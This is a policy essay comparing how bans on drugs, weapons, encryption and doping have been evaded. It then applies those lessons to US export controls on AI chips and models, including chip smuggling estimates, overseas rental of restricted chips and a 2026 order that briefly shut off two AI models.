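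If ordinary computers double in speed every two years, a limit set at ten times their current speed will apply to them in less than seven years. The government must then raise the limit or restrict a product that foreign companies may also sell. Buyers can also get around the limit by combining chips, but this is less effective because calculations that don't divide easily among many processors lose much of the added speed in communication between them.

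A determined state can also learn to make a good that it can't buy. When the United States refused to sell Turkey armed drones, Turkey developed its own and became a major exporter. Lewis says American controls on chips similarly encouraged China to invest in its chip industry. China might have made that investment anyway. Most of his examples are controls that failed, but he counts those on military jet engine components as a success because they protected the knowledge of how to make the parts as well as the parts.

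### How this differs from drug smuggling

Unlike most drug smuggling, evasion of arms controls is often government policy, as doping was in Russia. The KGB worked for the Soviet state, and the governments that armed Bosnia and the Libyan factions were pursuing their own foreign policies. Officials can also make a forbidden sale look legal. Japan's trade ministry registered Toshiba's machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and Norway's trade ministry listed the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant.

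These trades also involve fewer and larger transactions than the drug trade. When police seize a load of cocaine, other traffickers can replace it, and users barely notice. Liberia lost half of its order when Slovakia detained a single helicopter. Heavy weapons and specialized machines are therefore easier to control than drugs, as long as the authorities want to control them. Rifles and ammunition are closer to drugs, because many small suppliers can replace a lost shipment. But even a single purchase that evades the controls can do lasting damage. The Soviet navy needed only a few milling machines to make quiet propellers for many submarines.

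States work hard to get weapons and military technology, as the hypothesis about advantage goods predicts. But their success at evading controls may be due more to their resources than to the strength of their motive, as with the major powers that made their own cryptography.

Punishing a government is harder than punishing a drug dealer. In 2001 the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions on Liberia for arming rebels in Sierra Leone, which set a precedent for penalizing a state that breaks an embargo on its neighbor. The Council has never penalized one of its permanent members in this way, and any of them could veto such a resolution.

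## Who reports violations, and where supply can be stopped

A state that breaks a weapons ban is hard to punish, but it usually has enemies who would like to expose it. Few people would gain anything by exposing a heroin user. The strongest argument that advantage goods are easier to ban than pleasure goods starts from this difference. It has four premises:

1. A violation puts somebody else at a disadvantage, which gives that person or state a motive to report it.
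2. The violator often has to use the advantage where rivals can see it.
3. There are few buyers, and they have careers, allies or trade to lose.
4. Production may pass through a chokepoint, a stage run by so few firms or states that controlling them controls the good.

Each premise holds for some advantage goods and fails for others.

### Rivals as informants

Trevor Graham, a sprint coach, alerted the US Anti-Doping Agency to the steroid THG. Several of his own sprinters failed drug tests, and the agency later banned him for life, but he coached rivals of athletes who were using THG, which gave him a reason to inform. Drug dealers also sometimes inform on competing dealers.

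Iran's nuclear program also has many hostile observers. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the program, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Murphy (2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations. Despite these complaints, Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and it refuses to discuss monitoring while it is under threat of attack.

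A complaint can help end an agreement that limits both sides. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty between the two countries. Russia denied it. The United States left the treaty in 2019, partly over the alleged violation and partly because China, which had never joined, was building similar missiles.

### Advantages that rivals can't see

Some competitive advantages have to be used in the open, as when a doped sprinter races in public or a helicopter gunship flies. Codebreaking has to stay secret, because a government that reads an enemy's messages loses the advantage once the enemy finds out. Nuclear weapons fall in between. They deter an enemy only if the enemy believes they exist, but suspicion may be enough, as with Israel, which has never announced that it has any.

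Monitors need to detect a weapon before anyone uses it, because rivals who learn of it only then have learned too late. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that producing material for a bomb requires large plants or releases detectable emissions, while a state can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. Inspectors and satellites therefore concentrate on the material.

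Even large plants can escape notice. The IAEA largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War because its inspectors visited only the sites that governments declared. It later gained broader inspection powers, but only in countries that agree to them.

### Buyers with much to lose

Police in a large city face thousands of drug dealers, while a ban on nuclear weapons has to restrain fewer than 200 states, many of which depend on a powerful ally. South Korea and Taiwan both relied on American protection when they pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and both stopped under American pressure. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Carnegie and Carson, found that the United States generally had more leverage over countries that relied on it for trade or aid, and over programs at an early stage.

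However, a buyer who would lose a lot if punished may lose even more by going without the banned good. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who became Pakistan's leader after it lost a war to India in 1971, said Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to get the bomb. Sanctions did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

### Where production can be stopped

Knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb spread quickly, but Carl Robichaud argues in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that enriched uranium and plutonium remain the limiting factor. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb, and weapons makers want a share of about 90%. Reaching that share usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to extract it from used fuel.

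A chokepoint works only if the suppliers cooperate. In the 1950s and 1960s, nuclear suppliers competed to sell their technology, and the United States promoted civilian reactors abroad. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, the main exporters agreed on common restrictions.

Controlling a chokepoint also does little about material that has already passed through it. The IAEA can't verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for perhaps ten bombs after further enrichment. As metal, it would take up about 23 liters.

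Goods that give no competitive advantage can have chokepoints too. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post about past bans, describes the ban on CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damaged the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, eighteen companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter. CFCs were only 3% of its sales, and it backed a ban once it had developed substitutes.

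Whether a good has a chokepoint depends on how people make it, not on why they want it. At least one recreational drug had a chokepoint too. In the early 1980s American officials persuaded the few countries whose factories made methaqualone, the sedative in Quaaludes, to restrict production, and the drug nearly disappeared from the United States. Armies wanted encryption software for the advantage it gave, but it had no chokepoint because anyone could copy it.

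### When rivals keep quiet

Carnegie and Carson examined what the United States did when it learned of 13 secret nuclear programs. It publicized eight and tried to hide those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In all five of those cases, American officials thought that the country would not give up its program and that several other countries might respond by seeking nuclear weapons.

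Exposing a violation can lead to more violations, because it shows the violator's neighbors that they face a threat and shows everyone else that violations are more common and less disgraceful than they thought. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote of Israel's nuclear weapons in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

Suppose that having nuclear weapons is worth 100 to a state if its neighbor has them and nothing otherwise, and that a weapons program costs 40. If the state thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbor has nuclear weapons, the expected benefit of a program is 20, so the state doesn't start one. Proof that the neighbor has them raises the expected benefit to 100, so the state starts a program.

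However, concealing violations can lead a state to arm itself against a neighbor that has no weapons. Suppose the state thinks there is a 50% chance that its neighbor has them. Silence from the United States would be reassuring if it always exposed violators, but if it sometimes hides them, the state learns little from that silence and the expected benefit of its own weapons program is still about 50.

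Carnegie and Carson's theory fits all 13 cases, but that is too few to rule out other explanations. The United States also had political reasons to protect several of the five countries. Pakistan, for example, was helping the United States arm the Afghan resistance to the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Only Iraq was breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the other four had not joined it at the time.

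Governments also keep quiet about violations to protect their spies and satellites. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* describes how the United States withheld what it knew about Pakistan's nuclear program in 1978, even though publicity would have made it easier to organize international pressure. After the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, intelligence officials complained that the Soviets now knew what mistakes to avoid.

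International organizations can help states report violations by keeping the intelligence they share secret. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) found that members shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once the agency could protect it better, and that undeclared nuclear facilities became less common. The IAEA's inspection powers also grew in the 1990s, so secrecy may not be the only cause.

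Rivals who are also cheating have another reason to stay silent. A doped cyclist who accused a teammate risked exposing himself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of another member at short notice, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Some may have feared an inspection in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

### Nuclear weapons and the forecasts

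In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that together they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

According to Asterisk, Kennedy based his warning on a secret study that named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973. China and Israel had it by then. India and South Africa acquired it later, though South Africa has since dismantled its weapons. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never acquired it.

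The forecasts may have been a poor baseline. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) found that experts had consistently overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. Kennedy also had a reason to sound alarmed, because he was seeking a nuclear test ban treaty.

A better comparison is with the number of countries that explored building nuclear weapons. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 that at least explored a weapons program, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. So most countries that launched a program succeeded, and the larger drop came earlier, when governments decided whether to launch one.

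The difficulty of getting the material probably influenced many of those decisions. Robichaud also credits American and Soviet protection of allies, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a growing norm against the bomb. The treaty was weak at first, and it let five states keep their weapons. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. The ban has worked much better at stopping new states from getting the bomb than at persuading nuclear powers to give it up.

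### Chemical weapons

In ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), the military historian Bret Devereaux argues that modern armies gave up chemical weapons because the weapons are not very effective. A mask and protective suit cost roughly $500 per soldier and stop most of the harm, but no equipment a soldier can carry stops a large bomb. Gas also contaminates ground that a fast-moving army may want to cross. In the First World War, gas killed about 91,000 soldiers, around 1% of the military dead.

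Devereaux points out that the United States and Russia have refused to join the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions but have destroyed their chemical weapons stockpiles. He concludes that great powers accept bans only on weapons that are no longer useful to them.

His theory also explains who still uses gas. Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iranian troops who often lacked basic equipment, and the Syrian government used it on besieged towns. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but *Why Chemical Weapons are Not Quite Cricket*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes another chemical attack after that. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent to drive Ukrainian soldiers from their trenches, and Russia denied it. Such use would fit the theory too, since the front had barely moved for months.

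However, a speaker in the Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018) observes that after that war, states were more likely to use gas against weaker victims. Weak victims have less protection, as Devereaux argues, but they also can't retaliate, and powerful countries may ignore their complaints. Fear of condemnation probably also restrains some governments. The ban is easier to obey because gas gives a modern army little advantage, so compliance is weak evidence that states would give up a weapon they badly wanted.

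### The secret Soviet program

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no routine inspections. Supply is also hard to stop at any one point, because equipment for making vaccines can grow anthrax. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. The program had tens of thousands of employees, many of them in an organization that posed as a civilian drug developer.

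In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The size of the Soviet biological weapons program became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Even then, Britain and the United States first raised the matter with Soviet leaders in private.

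An insider therefore did more than a superpower's intelligence services to expose the violation. Insiders also exposed the Russian doping program. The American government suspected the violation but did not revive its own biological weapons program, which it had ended in 1969. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so falling behind in biological weapons did it little harm. A rival without another deterrent might have revived its program.

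### Restraint and military need

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, thinks states hold back from promising technologies more often than people assume. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states pursued or considered, and they abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans to scatter radioactive dust on their enemies, although an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb was never built.

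Many of these cases are compatible with Devereaux's view. Ordinary nuclear weapons made radioactive dust unnecessary, and Teller's bomb was far larger than any target required. Maas acknowledges that officials often judged a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. But he finds that treaty commitments, public pressure and concern about risks mattered in some cases.

Sweden fits Devereaux's argument less well. It had the expertise to build a bomb, belonged to no alliance and lay close to the Soviet Union, but it gave up its nuclear weapons program around the end of the 1960s. Swedish leaders may have expected American help in a war even without an alliance.

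Recent withdrawals from the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines support Devereaux. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, left the treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they decided they might need the mines. States do seem to give up useful weapons when they feel safe, but they may want them back if that changes.

Maas warns that restraint will be harder with AI. Some abandoned technologies would have needed many years of work before they became useful, whereas AI is profitable while it is still being developed.

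### Missing cases

A failed ban produces seizures, trials and scandals, while a weapon that officials considered and dropped may leave only a memo in an archive. Maas therefore suspects that people underestimate how common restraint is. But a successful secret violation also leaves little trace. Iraq would have counted as a success for nuclear inspections until its secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991.

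Governments are also more likely to sign treaties banning weapons they can do without, so the record of treaties may make bans look easier than they would be for more useful weapons. No major power would agree to ban artillery, for example, so nobody knows how well such a ban would work.

Researchers then choose which cases to study. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use nuclear weapons to draw lessons for AI. Nuclear weapons are unusually well documented and unusually favorable for stopping supply, because few other goods depend on a material that is so hard to make.

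### The cases compared

| Good | Kind of ban | Main motive | Ease of copying | Suppliers | Who complains | How the ban failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin and cocaine | Domestic prohibition | Pleasure, addiction | Moderate | Many | Neighbors of street markets | Leak |
| Alcohol, 1920–33 | Domestic prohibition | Pleasure | Easy | Many | Temperance campaigners | Leak that grew |
| Doping drugs | Mutual limit | Advantage | Moderate | Many | Some rivals and insiders | Leak; collapse in cycling |
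| Study drugs | Domestic prohibition | Mixed | Moderate | Many resellers | Almost nobody | Leak |
| Strong encryption | Denial control | Mixed | Almost free | Many | US security agencies | Wide evasion, then repeal |
| Small arms under embargo | Denial control | Advantage | Moderate | Many | Enemies, UN panels | Leak |
| Heavy weapons under embargo | Denial control | Advantage | Hard | Few | Enemies, UN panels | Held in part, except against patron states |
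| Cold War technology | Denial control | Advantage | Hard | Few | US government | Leak, after some delay |
| Nuclear weapons | Mutual limit; denial control for nonmembers | Advantage | Hard | Few | Rivals, inspectors | Mostly held; a few new nuclear states |
| Chemical weapons | Mutual limit | Advantage, often small | Moderate | Many potential | Victims and their allies | Mostly held; some use against weak opponents |
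| Biological weapons | Mutual limit | Advantage, uncertain | Fairly easy | Many potential | Defectors, some rivals | One huge secret violation; no open collapse |

The number of suppliers best predicts how easily a ban is evaded. Evasion usually became routine when a good had many suppliers, and was usually slow, expensive or dependent on a friendly government when it had few. This pattern fits nine of the 11 cases. The exceptions are chemical and biological weapons, which many states could make but few do, probably because most armies have better alternatives.

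The motive for use predicts much less about whether a ban holds. Bans on pleasure goods all leaked, but so did those on doping and small arms, while the ban on nuclear weapons, which give an enormous advantage, mostly held. Rivals complained about nearly all the goods that give an advantage, but the bans on those goods had very different results. The kind of ban may affect how it fails, since the only ban in the table that clearly collapsed, in cycling, was a mutual limit.

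Eleven cases are too few to settle the question. If somebody filled in the five columns from the kind of ban to who complains by tossing a coin for each entry, there would be an almost 30% chance that at least one column matched the outcomes, or their exact opposite, in nine or more cases. The real entries are judgments by people who already know how the bans turned out. Goods that are hard to copy also tend to have few suppliers, so these cases can't show which of the two matters more.

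## AI chips and models under export control

Advanced AI chips have few suppliers, which should make them easy to control. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep these chips out of China. Chinese AI companies want them largely to catch up with American companies, and the American government wants to stay ahead, so this is a denial control on an advantage good.

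### Four years of rules

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, issued the first rule, which limited how fast a chip could calculate and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted ones but exchanged data more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies, estimates that they bought nearly 240,000 A800s and H800s before BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted them too.

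Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, a leading chip at the time. Its fast memory made it good at running finished models, but it was less useful for training new ones.

The rules have since moved in both directions:

| Date | What the US government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models | Tighter on paper |
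| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Lifted the restrictions on the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 sales to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licenses to export the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) dropped that presumption, with conditions. An American laboratory has to test the chips, and shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received. BIS still presumes refusal for better chips. It also presumes refusal for H200s that a Chinese company wants to install in another country, so on paper the company has a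 better chance of importing an H200 than of putting one in its own data center in Malaysia.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips from foreign owners outside China. BIS began to map this trade that summer, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). Under a rule that took effect on November 19, exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is the performance of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small fraction of what a large AI data center has. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

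Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A large gap remains because Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

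### The main cases

Most of what outsiders know about chip smuggling comes from journalists and a few criminal cases, and courts have decided few of the allegations.

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged several people there, including a co-founder, alleging that they sent Nvidia servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The front company was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, while all of Thailand's data centers together have only a few hundred.

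Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

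In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million. One of them, the chief executive of the cloud company Aperia, has pleaded not guilty. A smaller American case, in which 1,776 H100 chips are believed to have reached China, ended in a plea deal.

Grunewald notes that in most of these cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. Nvidia and its server makers are well placed to notice such orders, but they also profit from filling them.

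### Counting the smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. Its central estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the central figure, smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power inside China.

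Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. The first estimates how many chips left the legal supply chain. Researchers added up the chips in public allegations and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which Supermicro and Megaspeed accounted for almost 90%. They then reduced this total to allow for false reports and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

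A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed detection rate. If three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips reached China, along with half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the rest, the total is about 190,000. If the reports are 80% accurate overall, that falls to about 150,000. If investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times as large, or about 600,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The simplified calculation gives 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection can explain nearly all of the range.

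No one has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25%, based partly on estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It gives the upper end of its range as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

Epoch AI prefers to compare chip smuggling with fraud rather than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier deals. A customs officer who finds cocaine in a truck learns little about last year's trucks. A server sale leaves invoices, bank transfers and serial numbers, and the buyer has to keep the machine in a building with a large supply of electricity. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Estimates of undetected fraud also depend on assumptions, and American investigators can't get Chinese buyers' records.

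Epoch AI's second method estimates smuggling from black-market sales in China, multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Typical values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, the 2024 total is about 145,000. For the whole period through 2025, the method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

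Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the first, but the combined median was closer to the second because averaging lopsided distributions pushes the median up. The Washington think tank CNAS had already published an estimate for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), and ChinaTalk had extended it through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
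|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are closer for the number of chips than for computing power because Epoch AI assumed that more of the smuggled chips were new, powerful models. Their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS, and all three used the same few newspaper investigations. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. News of the Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's estimate for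 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Evidence since April could lower or raise Epoch AI's total of public allegations. If Nvidia really has found Megaspeed's missing chips, the total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000. But Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That report relies on two people who know her, and some of those chips may already be in the total.

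Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and some of the servers may have contained no AI chips. But Malaysia is only one route, so the gap is consistent with an estimate in the hundreds of thousands.

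Nanos and colleagues estimate a higher total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, enough electricity for roughly a million H100s. Their figure includes 2026, and some of their evidence is in data that their firm sells.

### Did the H20 ban increase smuggling?

Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips by April 2025, when the United States began to require licenses for them. The ban lasted until July. In those months, smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. In May, several distributors began to offer the B200, a much more powerful chip.

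Epoch AI converts the $1 billion in smuggled chips into about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 sales had supplied roughly the same amount of computing power per quarter, if they were steady from early 2024 on. So the smuggled chips could have replaced most of the computing power that the ban took away.

The ban may not have caused the smuggling. The B200 was shipping worldwide in large numbers for the first time, and smugglers would have wanted it whether or not the H20 was legal. Demand for AI chips was also rising quickly. The Supermicro defendants allegedly sent B200s to China as early as April, and orders that large probably took longer to arrange than the few weeks since the ban. No comparable count exists for the months just before the ban, so the Financial Times may have found a black market that already existed.

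Epoch AI's estimates can't show whether the H20 ban increased smuggling, because they assume that some vendors sold far more chips during the ban. The best evidence that it did is that black-market demand seemed to drop when the United States lifted the ban. But China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether black-market sales recovered. The ban probably increased smuggling, since it removed a legal substitute, but nobody knows by how much.

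### What a low markup implies

Smuggled chips sell in China for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Cocaine in the United States sold for about 100 times its wholesale price in Colombia. This suggests that smuggling chips is much less risky, relative to their value, than smuggling cocaine.

The formula for drug prices gives an upper limit on that risk. If lost shipments were chip smugglers' only cost, they could break even after losing a third of their chips at a markup of 1.5, or half at a markup of 2. The markup also has to cover front companies and shipping and compensate for the risk of prison, so smugglers must expect to lose fewer chips than that, and fewer still if they make large profits.

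The markup is low as a percentage but large in dollars. The New York Times reported one case in which about 2,000 chips that would have cost $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million. The markup was more than $25,000 per chip, about twice the increase in the price of a kilogram of cocaine between Bogotá and Miami. Suppose the organizer of the deal would accept a prison term for $10 million and thinks he has a 25% chance of getting one. He would need $2.5 million to take that risk, less than 5% of the $53 million markup. Prison deters him less than it would deter a street dealer because he takes the risk once for a large quantity of valuable goods.

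Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent the same chips legally abroad, which limited what they would pay a smuggler, so a low price doesn't mean they care little about the chips. If the new rule against renting works, markups should rise, and smuggling will become more profitable for anyone who can still do it.

CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit on just three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all American export controls. CNAS recommended paying informants a share of the fines, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial crimes. Such payments would give employees of server makers and shipping companies a reason to report their own firms, even though they gain nothing from the American lead in AI.

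### Legal sales, legal rentals and Beijing's own limits

Buying and selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so sellers there can advertise openly, whereas a heroin dealer who posted his inventory online would soon be arrested. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered these data unreliable. Only the people outside China who divert the chips face much risk.

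Renting probably gave Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did. ChinaTalk estimated what they had by early 2026:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Smuggled chips make up a sixth of the total here but a third of Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI counts only chips inside China and so leaves out the rented ones.

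ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use the rented chips for large training runs because signals take too long to travel between countries. This is doubtful, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and a researcher in Beijing can wait an extra tenth of a second for a reply.

The Chinese government has also refused chips that the United States was willing to sell. It restricted imports of the H20 after the chip became legal again in July 2025, and it similarly resisted the H200. According to the newsletter AI Central, Nvidia had recorded no revenue from H200 sales to China by April 2026 because Beijing chose to direct demand toward Chinese suppliers. Huawei, the largest of these, planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chip by the end of the year. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China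 under license by November.

A government would be unlikely to turn away a chip that it believed would decide the contest with its rival. But Beijing may expect to gain more from having its own chip industry, which the United States can't cut off. Chinese AI companies have less reason to wait for that industry, because they are competing now. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, though Moonshot disputes the documents. A company can therefore have a stronger motive than its government to obtain a banned good, and the reverse may also be true.

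### Turning off a model

On June 12, 2026, the United States applied export controls to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic, which makes the models, shut them off for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30.

For those 18 days the ban was almost perfectly effective, which no drug ban has ever been. This was possible because Anthropic ran the models for its customers and could stop at any time. But the order also cut off Americans. A company that sells subscriptions online doesn't normally know its customers' nationality, so shutting off everyone was probably the only quick way to comply. If the order had lasted, Anthropic would have had to check its users' identities, and some foreigners would have borrowed or bought American accounts.

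BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, required licenses to export the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS never enforced the rule and formally removed this control in November 2026. American companies still have strong reasons to guard their weights, since a competitor who stole them would get an expensive product without paying to develop it.

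No order could shut off an open-weight model in this way, because people who have downloaded it can keep using it, as with PGP. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and a few months behind the best closed ones. A foreign company that loses access to an American model can therefore switch to one that is a little worse, and an order like the one in June gives American companies a lead of at most those few months.

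Free copying also removes the competitive advantage of having a model, since every company can download the same one. The model keeps only its direct usefulness, the *a* in the formula for advantage goods. Companies can still gain an edge by running more copies or running them faster, but they need chips to do that. Controls on chips therefore limit the use of open-weight models, even though controls on the models themselves would be hopeless.

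### A heavy leak and a large gap

By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and rented chips provided about 1.4 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power available to Chinese companies. Critics can fairly say that these ways around the controls doubled China's supply.

But 2.8 million was only about 14% of the world's total of roughly 20 million. The controls probably account for a good part of this gap, though American companies have also spent more on data centers. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, which suggests that Chinese developers badly wanted American ones. Buyers of smuggled chips also get no service from Nvidia, though ChinaTalk is unsure how much this hampers large clusters.

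Both verdicts can be true because the American government mainly wants to stay ahead. Each dose of heroin that gets past the police can harm its user, no matter how much they seize. A smuggled chip matters less to the American lead if American companies install ten more in the meantime. A ban on goods that give a competitive advantage can therefore achieve much of its purpose even if many of them get through, as CoCom's export controls arguably did.

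This defense works less well for dangers that depend on a fixed amount of computing power. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, was about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. The smuggled chips were spread among many Chinese buyers, so no single company had that much from smuggling alone. But if a certain amount of computing power is enough to train a model that can help attack power grids, a government with that much gains the ability even if its rival has seven times as much.

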